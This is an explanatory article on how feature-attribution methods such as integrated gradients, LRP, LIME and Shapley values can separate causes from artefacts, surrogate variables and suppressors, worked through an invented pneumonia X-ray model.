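# Using explanations to tell causes from artefacts and surrogate variables in machine learning models

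## How a model can be right for the wrong reason

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. To build one that detects pneumonia, developers collect chest X-rays, label each one "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and run a training algorithm that adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. The algorithm tends to make the program rely on any property of the image that goes with the label, whatever the reason they go together. The model can therefore be usually right but depend on something that has no bearing on the disease, such as a word stamped in the corner of the film.

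Explanation methods are techniques for finding out what a model's output depends on. Some score each part of the input by its contribution; others search for the smallest change to the input that would alter the output. Developers use them, among other things, to catch models that depend on the wrong thing. To do so, they must distinguish what influences the output from what influences the outcome. The output is whatever the model returns, and the outcome is the real state of affairs it should predict. For the X-ray model, the outcome is whether the patient has pneumonia. The label is somebody's record of the outcome and can be wrong.

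### The roles a feature can play

In an invented example, a hospital's model receives a chest X-ray and a few entries from the patient's record, and returns a probability of pneumonia. Each entry, and each recognisable property of the X-ray, is a feature. All the features below could improve the model's predictions, but for different reasons.

Weakened immunity is a cause of pneumonia, and lung opacity, the white patch that an infected lung leaves on an X-ray film, is an effect of it. The word "PORTABLE" in the corner of some films is neither a cause nor an effect of pneumonia. The hospital has a fixed scanner and a portable one that stamps this word on its films, and staff wheel the portable one to patients who cannot leave their beds. A severe stroke keeps a patient in bed and often makes swallowing difficult, which raises the risk of pneumonia. The stroke is therefore a confounder, a common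 cause of the marker and the outcome. The marker is an artefact because it entered the data through the way staff collected them and is correlated with the label.

The record also shows whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. It has no field for how strongly the doctor suspects pneumonia, so the order serves as a surrogate variable, or proxy, for that suspicion. The scanner's exposure setting is unrelated to pneumonia, but an underexposed film looks whiter, so a model given the setting can discount whiteness that comes from the machine rather than the lung. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it improves prediction only by cancelling noise in another feature.

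| Feature | Role | Would changing the feature alone change whether the patient has pneumonia at the time of the scan? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened immunity | Cause | Yes, if the change comes early enough |
| Lung opacity | Effect | No |
| "PORTABLE" marker | Artefact, through a common cause | No |
| Antibiotic order | Surrogate for the doctor's suspicion | No, though the drug may cure the patient later |
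| Exposure setting | Suppressor | No |

Researchers draw such relations as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the invented hospital, one arrow runs from weakened immunity to pneumonia and another from pneumonia to opacity. Severe stroke has arrows to pneumonia and to the bedside scan, which has an arrow to the marker. A longer chain runs from pneumonia through the symptoms and the doctor's suspicion to the antibiotic order. Exposure has a single arrow, to the whiteness of the picture, and opacity also has an arrow to whiteness. No arrow joins the marker and pneumonia.

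An arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) define this as forcing A to different values changing the likelihood of B while everything else stays constant. Association can also follow arrows backwards, so the marker is associated with pneumonia through their shared cause, stroke. If an analyst compares stroke patients only with other stroke patients, the marker no longer carries any information about pneumonia.

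An artefact can also be less visible than a mark stamped on an image, as in Castro and colleagues' prostate cancer example. Suppose a research group's high-resolution scans come mostly from younger men, and ordinary clinical scans from older men. A model trained on data in which scanner and age vary together may then learn to predict cancer risk from image quality.

Drawing the graph requires assumptions about how the ward works. If pneumonia itself confines some patients to bed, the graph needs another arrow from pneumonia to the bedside scan, and the marker becomes partly an effect of the disease. Researchers cannot tell which version is right from a spreadsheet of markers and diagnoses alone. They also need to know why staff use the portable scanner, so Castro and colleagues advise researchers to reconstruct how a data set was produced before training a model on it.

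Associations can also arise without a common cause, purely from how the people in the data were selected. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 1,000 have pneumonia and 1,000 have a broken rib. The two conditions are unrelated, so 100 people have both. The hospital X-rays only the 1,900 people who have at least one of the conditions. Of the 1,000 patients with a broken rib, 100 have pneumonia, the same 10% as in the town. The 900 patients with intact ribs all have pneumonia, because otherwise they would not have been X-rayed. Intact ribs are therefore a perfect sign of pneumonia on these films, even though the two are unrelated in the town. In the graph, being scanned is a collider, a common effect of two variables, and restricting the data to one value of a collider creates an association between its causes. This is called selection bias. Real selection is seldom so absolute, but it is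 hard to avoid. In skin cancer research, for example, Castro and colleagues point out that only patients whose lesion already looked suspicious have the biopsy that supplies the label.

### Observing and intervening

The word "forcing" in the definition of a cause refers to intervening on a variable, which means setting its value from outside rather than observing the value it already has. Statisticians write P(pneumonia | marker) for the share of patients with pneumonia among those whose films carry the marker. They write P(pneumonia | do(marker)) for the share there would be if somebody stamped the marker on films regardless of the patient. In the invented hospital, the observed share is high, but the share under intervention equals the rate of pneumonia among all the patients, because stamping a film doesn't affect whether the patient has pneumonia.

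Castro and colleagues give the example of sunlight, which damages skin cells and also raises vitamin D levels. Vitamin D levels therefore predict skin damage, but according to their graph, taking vitamin D supplements doesn't affect the damaged cells.

Like vitamin D, an effect such as lung opacity is not a useful target for treatment. A drug that made the lungs transparent to X-rays would clear the film but leave the infection untreated. Opacity is still useful for diagnosis. Physicians have always reasoned from effects back to causes, as from fever to infection, and a model that does the same makes no error. A diagnostic model therefore doesn't have to rely only on causes of the disease, but it should use features whose link to the disease will still hold for new patients.

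The direction of causation between image and label can depend on where the label came from. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand. A laboratory result would be the same, but a radiologist's reading of the image would change. A model trained on such readings therefore learns to imitate the radiologist, who may also have looked at blood tests.

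An intervention might change the outcome, the model's output, or both. If someone stamps "PORTABLE" on a healthy patient's film, the lungs don't change, but the output of a model that uses the marker goes up. The marker is therefore a cause of the output but not of the outcome. If a doctor cancels the antibiotic order, a model that relies on the order returns a lower probability of pneumonia, while the patient, now untreated, gets worse. Conversely, weakened immunity can be a cause of the outcome but have no direct influence on the output if the developers left that field out of the inputs.

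By default, explanation methods explain "the model, not the world", as Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper that is strongly critical of much of the field. The paper distinguishes two mistakes that are easily confused. An explanation can be wrong about the model, when it presents a mere correlation inside the program as the cause of the output. It can also be right about the model while its reader draws a false conclusion about the world. For example, a reader might correctly learn that a marker for portable scans raised the output, then wrongly infer that portable scanning endangers patients.

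Suppressors lead to that mistake more than anything else does. Afroogh and colleagues imagine a loan default model that uses age only to remove the influence of age from other, predictive variables. An explanation would list age as important even though age and default are unrelated. The exposure setting would appear in an explanation in the same way. This point follows from the definitions, so a reader can accept it without sharing the paper's low opinion of explanation methods.

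### Why accuracy does not reveal the problem

Suppose the hospital gives its developers 1,000 films, 500 from patients with pneumonia and 500 from patients without. The marker appears on 490 of the films with pneumonia and on 10 of those without. A rule that ignores the lungs and returns "pneumonia" whenever the marker is present gets 490 films right in each group, an accuracy of 98%. Developers normally hold back part of their data to test the finished model, but the held-back films come from the same wards, so the rule scores about 98% on them too.

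A second hospital uses its portable scanner for half of all patients, sick or not. Of 500 patients with pneumonia, 250 have the marker, and of 500 without pneumonia, 250 lack it. The same rule is therefore right for 500 of the 1,000 patients, no better than chance. It could do even worse in a hospital that used the portable scanner mainly to screen healthy staff. If the marker matched the label in only 10% of cases there, the rule would be right in only 10%.

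A model that bases its predictions on the lungs and is right 90% of the time in every hospital would be less accurate than the marker rule at the first hospital, so developers who choose between the two by accuracy there would choose the marker rule.

Average accuracy hides this because the marker and the label disagree in only a few films. The original films fall into four groups, by label and by marker. The marker rule classifies every film correctly in the two large groups and every film wrongly in the two small ones, pneumonia without the marker and marker without pneumonia. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy in the group where it performs worst, is therefore 0%. Only someone who already suspected the marker could have computed this figure at the start.

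Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ran the experiment on real neural networks. They built data sets of 1,000 images with two equally common classes and an artefact that matched the class in 98% of cases. They used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, the step at which developers pick the best version of a model. In the simplest set, which consists of artificial pictures of a small red square, the class depends on the brightness of the square and the artefact is the brightness of the background. The network scored 97.5% in validation but 51.1% on test images in which the background had no relation to the class. With microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals whose pictures differ in colour, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 55.3%. Each class had a rare group of images in which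 the artefact did not match the class, and the validation set included only two images from each group, too few to influence which version was picked. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either, because both networks classified all their training images correctly, including the eight in each rare group, which they had evidently memorised.

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the artefact severe, but it did less damage when it was harder to pick up than a bright background. A network trained to recognise blond hair, with the sex of the person as the artefact, averaged 72.7% across the four groups. Only one of their data sets, images of ovarian follicles, had a natural imbalance. The network was meant to judge maturity from layers of cells, but mature follicles also tend to be large. It scored 84.5% on the test images and 48.1% in the worst group. Few people would be alarmed by an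 overall score of 84.5%, and this case is probably closer to what a developer would meet in practice.

A decision rule that scores well on the available data by relying on an artefact, and fails when the artefact changes, is called a shortcut, or Clever Hans behaviour. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that it was responding to small, unwitting movements of questioners who knew the answer. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, apply the name to models that appear to perform a complex task while exploiting irrelevant signals in the data.

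In their notation, the developer wants a function f(x) of the whole input x but gets g(z), where z is the part of the input that holds the artefact. As long as z predicts the label about as well as x does, nothing in training favours f over g. Pathak and colleagues list test data that share the training data's biases as one cause of the problem.

### What "spurious" means

Most papers on the subject call the marker's association with pneumonia spurious, but they mean different things by the word. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, produced by chance or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, analysed 287 machine learning papers and found that 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. Papers more often called a correlation spurious because it fails to hold on new data (126 papers, 44%), is irrelevant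 to the task (104, 36%), harms people (80, 28%), or is one a human would not use (53, 18%). A paper could fall into several categories, and sorting them took judgement, so the shares are rough, but the causal definition was clearly rare. Bell and Wang attribute this largely to the difficulty of establishing causes from a fixed dataset, where researchers cannot intervene.

A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not in another. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide are correlated because the moon governs both. A statistician would call that correlation spurious, yet it is very stable, and Bell and Wang note that a model could predict tides from it fairly well. Conversely, a correlation can be stable and informative but objectionable because using it causes harm. Online abuse does target minority groups, so mentions of those groups predict abuse, but an abuse detector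 that relies on them will flag harmless messages in which people mention who they are.

Irrelevance and instability are also difficult to use as criteria. ImageNet, a widely used image collection, has no category for "angler", so a photograph of an angler holding up a tench is labelled "tench". The person is irrelevant only because of this choice of labels. Every correlation is unstable under some conceivable change, and Bell and Wang complain that authors seldom say which changes they mean.

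Formal definitions do not remove this problem, as two recent ones show when applied to the X-ray model. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, counts any attribute that shifts the probability of a label as spurious, and treats the model's reliance on it separately. That separation is useful, but taken literally the definition covers lung opacity as well as the marker. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how networks represent concepts, defines a feature as spurious if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. Read strictly, this definition also includes opacity, since a patient can have pneumonia before anything shows on the film.

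*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines a spurious feature as one whose distribution, given the label, differs between training and test data. Under this definition, the marker is not spurious as long as every hospital uses its portable scanner in the same way, but opacity becomes spurious in a clinic that sees patients earlier, when the patches are fainter. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which is about the stored memories of AI agents, returns to a causal definition and calls an association spurious when it reflects no true arrow in the causal graph. Opacity is not spurious under this definition, but the antibiotic order is a doubtful case because only a chain of arrows connects it to pneumonia.

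The causal sense of "spurious" best fits the distinction between output and outcome. In this sense, an association is spurious if it comes neither from the feature causing the outcome nor from the outcome causing the feature, whether directly or through intermediate steps. The marker and the intact ribs therefore have spurious associations with pneumonia, while opacity and the antibiotic order do not. This definition does not settle whether a feature is safe to use. The antibiotic order is associated with pneumonia because the disease leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics, but it would still fail as a sign of pneumonia in a hospital where doctors give antibiotics to every patient before surgery.

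## What feature attributions measure

A feature attribution explains a model's output by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. Suppose the invented hospital's model returns a 90% probability of pneumonia for one patient, and its average output over all patients is 30%. Many attribution methods would divide the difference of 60 percentage points among the pixels of the film and the entries in the record. A developer who found 50 of those points assigned to the word "PORTABLE" would have good reason to distrust the model.

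The scores depend on the method as well as the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods applied to the same outputs on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5, where 1 means they put the features in the same order and about 0 means the orders are unrelated. Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to built-in assumptions that users rarely see.

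### Gradients and relevance

The simplest attributions use the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if one feature changed very slightly and the others stayed the same. In a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the features, the gradient for each feature is its weight, and developers often multiply this by the feature's value to get its contribution to the output. In a neural network, the gradient varies from one input to the next.

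A slope can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. When the feature is 2, the slope and the score are both zero, even though only that feature could have raised the output. The marker on an X-ray could also score zero if it has already pushed the model's output to its maximum, because making the marker slightly fainter would not change the output.

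Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, takes slopes along a whole path instead of at one point. The developer chooses a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of information, such as an all-black image. The program then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and averages the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

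Here F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is called completeness.

Integrated gradients measure how much each feature contributes to the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for a baseline, so the scores depend on the choice of baseline. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a pixel with the same value as the baseline scores zero, however the model uses it. An all-black baseline would therefore hide an artefact such as a blacked-out corner of the film.

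*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which works backwards through a neural network. A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit combines signals from the layer before. LRP divides the output score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed, then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If a unit has a relevance of 0.9 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, the first gets 0.6 and the second gets 0.3. *What is relevant in a text document?* sets out the conservation principle that the relevances in every layer add up to the output score.

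*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used this rule for the last part of its networks:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε × sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ))] × Rⱼ

R is relevance, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. The constant ε keeps the fraction from becoming very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, but some relevance is lost between layers as a result. A pixel with positive relevance supports the class, and one with negative relevance counts against it. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* notes that in a linear model a feature's contribution is its weight times its value, and LRP extends this idea to networks.

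LRP measures how a particular network computed its score. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different relevances for two networks that return the same output for every input, because the networks compute that output differently. The objection is serious if a developer wants to know whether the output depends on the marker, since the answer must be the same for both networks.

### LIME and Shapley values

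Other methods remove parts of the input and observe how the output changes, without examining the model's internal workings. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one such method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). For an X-ray, LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts these outputs from which patches are present, and each patch's weight in the linear model is its score. A simple model that imitates another in this way is called a surrogate model, a term unrelated to surrogate variables.

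The fitting minimises the sum of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² over all the copies, where f(z) is the real model's output for a copy z and g(z′) is the linear model's prediction from the list z′ of patches present. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original x grows, at a rate set by σ. A limit on the number of patches with non-zero coefficients in g keeps the explanation short. LIME therefore measures which parts of an input most affect the output when removed, among inputs similar to the original.

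Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find an artefact in a model trained to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from those about Christianity. The model classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME's explanation of one output gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the headers were removed, the model used the names of prolific posters instead.

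LIME can only detect effects that its patches or words can represent. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model classifies photographs as "retro" because of a sepia tint, greying out patches will not reveal this. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's sampling and fitting introduce uncertainty into the explanation.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the output takes the place of the winnings. One adds the features one at a time in some order, credits each with the change it makes, and averages the credits over all possible orders. The formula for feature i is:

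φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. Here n is the total number of features, and |S| is the number in S. The value function v(S) stands for the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 when S contains only one of them.

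Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, compare Shapley values and LIME using a model that predicts the probability that a driver will crash. Shapley values explain how the output for one driver differs from the average over all drivers, while LIME explains how it differs from the average over similar drivers. If similar drivers all share a risk factor, LIME may therefore give it little weight even when Shapley values give it a lot.

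For a given value function, Shapley values are the only scores with four properties. They add up to the total (efficiency), they are equal for features that always make the same difference (symmetry), they are zero for a feature that never makes any difference (dummy), and when two value functions are added together, so are their scores (linearity). Other attributions can also be reasonable. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two features, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients credit the whole output of 1 to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values credit 1/2 to each, because the output stays at 0 until both features have their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

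With n features there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, which is over a billion for 30 features, so in practice programs evaluate only a sample of the sets. A harder problem is that most models cannot run on an incomplete input. The program has to fill in the missing values, and the choice of values can change which feature the output is attributed to.

### One model, several sets of Shapley values

There are three main ways to define v(S), all of which average the output over possible values of the unknown features.

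Marginal values take the unknown features from randomly chosen patients, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], where E is the average, x_S the known values and X_R the remaining features. Conditional values take them only from patients who match on the known features, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Causal values take them from patients as they would be if someone had intervened to set the known features to those values, so v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The three definitions agree if the features are independent of each other, which is rare in real data.

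A small example shows how much they can differ. Two features, x₁ and x₂, each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The model is f = x₂, so it ignores x₁. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. The average output is 0, so there is 1 unit of credit to divide between the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) works through the general case.

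Two features can be added in only two orders. For marginal values, fixing x₁ at 1 leaves the average of x₂ at 0, so x₁ gets no credit when it comes first. It also gets none when it comes second, because the output is already 1. The credit is therefore 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

With conditional values, learning that x₁ is 1 raises the expected value of x₂ to 0.8, because the two are correlated. If x₁ comes first, it is credited with 0.8 and x₂ gets the remaining 0.2. If x₂ comes first, it gets 1 and x₁ gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ gets 0.4 and x₂ gets 0.6, so a feature the model does not use gets 40% of the credit.

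Causal values depend on where the correlation comes from. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₁ to 1 raises x₂ to 0.8 on average, and the credit is again (0.4, 0.6). If x₂ causes x₁, or a hidden common cause produces the whole correlation, setting x₁ has no effect on x₂, and the credit is (0, 1).

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional definition but average only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects, and so give up the symmetry property. If x₁ causes x₂, x₁ must come first, and the credit is (0.8, 0.2).

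| Shapley values | x₁ causes x₂ | x₂ causes x₁ | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Conditional | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Causal | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Asymmetric (conditional) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) |

The model and the data are the same throughout the table. As with the hospital's markers and diagnoses, the data alone do not show which column applies, so the user has to supply the causal direction. To compute asymmetric or causal values with the package that *shapr* (2025) describes, users must specify at least a partial causal ordering of the features. For causal values, they must also specify where there is confounding. Learning the direction from data is a separate problem that requires its own assumptions.

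### The dispute over the value function

The dispute began with SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017 and which made Shapley values popular for explaining models. They defined v(S) by the conditional average, but because this is hard to compute, their software used the marginal average as an approximation. Aas and colleagues set out to improve the approximation, while Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that v(S) should be defined by the marginal average.

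Janzing and colleagues distinguish a patient's true features from the numbers entered into the model. The true features may influence one another, but changing one input number leaves the others as they are. In this sense, each input is a cause of the output, and the average effect of setting some inputs while leaving the rest alone is exactly the marginal average. They stress that this claim is only about the model and holds regardless of what causes what in the outside world.

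Their counterexample to conditional values has two binary features that are always equal, and a model that returns the first. For the input (1, 1), conditional values give half of the credit to the second feature, although the model never uses it. The dummy property does not prevent this because it applies to the value function, not the model. Knowing the second feature changes the expected output, so that feature is not a dummy in the game.

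The argument for conditional values is that they use realistic inputs. Aas and colleagues want v(S) to be close to the output one would expect from the model when only the features in S are known. The conditional average is the guess that minimises the squared error. They warn that if the features are strongly correlated, treating them as independent can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Frye and colleagues give an example from census data, in which the marginal method can combine "never married" with "husband". No such person was in the training data, so the model's output for that combination may be arbitrary, but the method still uses it to compute the scores.

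The experiments on either side could not have settled the question, because each side measured accuracy in a way that assumed an answer to it. Janzing and colleagues tested both kinds of value on linear models, with simulated data and with smartphone sensor data, and found that marginal values came closer to the true contributions. However, they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from its average, which for a linear model is the marginal value. Aas and colleagues measured accuracy by closeness to the Shapley values that the conditional average defines.

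In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values, which they call "interventional" and "observational", should depend on the purpose. Their first application is a bank's model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. A rejected applicant wants to know what would change this model's output, so the explanation should be true to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The experiment illustrates the difference well, but it is weak independent evidence because this result was nearly guaranteed. In a logistic regression, a feature's marginal value measures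 exactly how much the log odds of default change when that feature is set to its average.

In the second application, biologists want to know which genes determine how a leukaemia responds to a drug. They care about the biology rather than the model, so the explanation should be true to the data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, chose 40 at random, and computed an artificial drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they gave some credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped.

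Marginal values worked about as well when the researchers trained a different linear model, one that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. The researchers computed the response from the genes, so no gene could be a consequence of the response. In hospital data, many features are consequences of the disease, so the result does not show that conditional values identify causes in general.

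Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, agree that the purpose matters, but they consider conditional values true to both the model and the data. In their example, a model returns its first feature and ignores a correlated second one. If the model is used in court and the features are earlier offences and race, the explanation should give race no credit, to show that the model does not use it. If the model is used in a hospital and the features are a high heart rate and obesity, Michiels and colleagues think obesity should get some credit because losing weight could lower the heart rate.

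They propose splitting each conditional value into a direct part and an indirect part that works through other features. In the example with correlation 0.8, the 0.4 that x₁ receives is entirely indirect, so a reader could see that the model itself does not use x₁, which would prevent the most obvious misreading. But the advice about losing weight depends on obesity raising the heart rate, and the conditional value would be the same if a raised heart rate caused obesity instead.

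Heskes and colleagues therefore want feature attributions to take the causal graph into account. They trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals from the season, the weather and the long-term trend. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature and gave the two days similar explanations. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Causal values, with season specified as a cause of weather, attributed the predictions to both season and temperature and explained the two days differently. Heskes and colleagues find this more natural, though they say user studies should still check whether such explanations meet practitioners' needs.

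Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, shows that marginal and causal values measure different things. In one of his examples, a gene influences smoking, smoking causes lung cancer, and lung cancer causes chest pain. The model predicts cancer from smoking alone. Marginal values give all the credit to smoking, while causal values divide it between smoking and the gene, because the gene influences the model's input. Neither gives any credit to chest pain. Basu assumes that the causal graph is known.

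Asymmetric values give extra credit to the earliest known causes. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and specified that age, sex, native country and race come before all other features in the causal order. Sex had a fairly small conditional value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses. A regulator concerned about discrimination might well want to know this, but the asymmetric value would mislead an applicant who asked what the model does with the entry for sex itself.

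Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change abruptly for no good reason. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When its output is 1, each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/4. If the user declares that the first feature precedes the second, the asymmetric values jump to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, even if the first has no causal effect on the second.

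### What each choice shows about an artefact

In the invented hospital, the marker and lung opacity are associated only through stroke. Suppose that marker strength and opacity are both standardised and have a correlation of 0.8, as in the example, and that the model uses only the marker. Marginal values then assign all of the credit to the marker. Conditional values assign 0.6 to the marker and 0.4 to opacity, so a developer might conclude that the model partly uses lung opacity.

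Now suppose the model uses only opacity. Marginal values correctly give the marker zero, but conditional values give it 0.4, which falsely suggests that the model uses it. Causal values match the marginal ones in both cases, as long as the user draws the graph correctly. If the user wrongly draws an arrow from the marker to opacity, causal values also give the marker 0.4, even though the model ignores it.

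If the record also contains the severity of the stroke, causal and asymmetric values can conceal the marker in another way. Suppose that severity causes the marker, again with a correlation of 0.8, and that the model uses only the marker. Causal values assign 0.4 to severity and 0.6 to the marker, while asymmetric values assign 0.8 to severity and 0.2 to the marker. Somebody reading the asymmetric scores would think that the model relied mainly on a cause of pneumonia, when it relied entirely on the marker. The scores do show where the information in the marker came from, which would help a developer who already knew about the marker and wanted to explain it.

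When developers have removed a sensitive or artefactual feature from a model's inputs, conditional values could help them check whether the remaining inputs still carry information about it. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit although the model did not use it. They note that simpler methods, such as checking the correlations directly, can also find surrogates for a removed feature. The credit shows only that information about the feature is available to the model through other features, and there may be a harmless reason for that.

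Marginal values are therefore the best of the four for finding out whether a model uses an artefact, but their unrealistic inputs are a weakness. Michiels and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can exploit those inputs to hide a model's bias from the explanation. Even without an attacker, replacing half of one patient's X-ray with half of another's could produce an image unlike any the model was trained on.

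None of the four calculations uses the outcome, which here is whether a patient has pneumonia. They need the model, the input, the distribution of the features and, in some cases, a causal graph of those features. Once the model is trained, the marker's score would be the same whether or not stamping a film caused pneumonia.

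## When importance scores and real associations come apart

An attribution method that never uses the outcome can give a high score to a feature unrelated to the outcome, and a score near zero to a feature closely associated with it. Both happen even in the most accurate models that the data allow. Suppressors cause the first problem even in linear models with only two inputs.

### High scores for unrelated features

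The exposure setting in the invented hospital is a simple example. Suppose for now that the outcome Y is the density of the lung, X₂ is the exposure, and X₁ is the whiteness of the film, all in suitable units. More exposure darkens the film, so X₁ = Y − X₂. Staff set the exposure without knowing anything about the lung, so X₂ is independent of Y. Rearranging gives Y = X₁ + X₂, so a linear model with a weight of 1 on each feature is always right. If the density is 5 and the exposure is 2, the whiteness is 3, and the model returns 3 + 2 = 5.

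This equation is Example B in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026). Reading the weights as importance suggests that the two features matter equally, although exposure by itself carries no information about the lung. The model's output is also independent of exposure, and Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model "uses" the feature at all. The answer depends on what one changes. If a radiographer raises the exposure from 2 to 4, the whiteness drops from 3 to 1 and the output stays at 5. If a clerk changes only the recorded setting from 2 to 4, the film stays the same and the output rises to 7. Many attribution methods, like the clerk, change one feature while leaving the others fixed.

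In Example A, the second feature removes only part of the noise. The outcome Y is +1 or −1, equally often. The features are X₁ = Y + H₁ and X₂ = H₂, where H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with mean 0, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. A model that had only X₂ could do no better than chance. But X₂ helps to estimate the noise in X₁, and the best estimate is (cs₁/s₂) × X₂. The most accurate rule subtracts this estimate from X₁ and looks at the sign of the result. If the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, they are:

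w₁ = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²) and w₂ = −w₁ × cs₁/s₂

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, cs₁/s₂ is about 1.01, so the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The uninformative feature gets the larger weight in absolute value. Subtracting it reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29, which raises accuracy from about 87% to about 97%.

Which of the two weights is larger depends partly on units. X₂ varies less than X₁, and standardising both features first gives weights in the proportion 0.94 to 0.50. In this two-feature problem, standardising always ranks the suppressor second, but its weight stays nonzero unless the noise is uncorrelated.

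Whiteness is a collider because lung density and exposure both affect it. Across all films, exposure is unrelated to density, but among equally white films, those with more exposure must show denser lungs. A model given both whiteness and exposure can use this association. *cc-Shapley* (2026) therefore treats suppression and collider bias as the same phenomenon, and also uses the term suppressor for features that carry some information of their own.

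### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues want a method to give a feature a non-zero score, beyond what sampling error could produce, only if the feature is associated with the outcome. They call this the statistical association property. A method can have this property and still fail to identify some features that are associated with the outcome.

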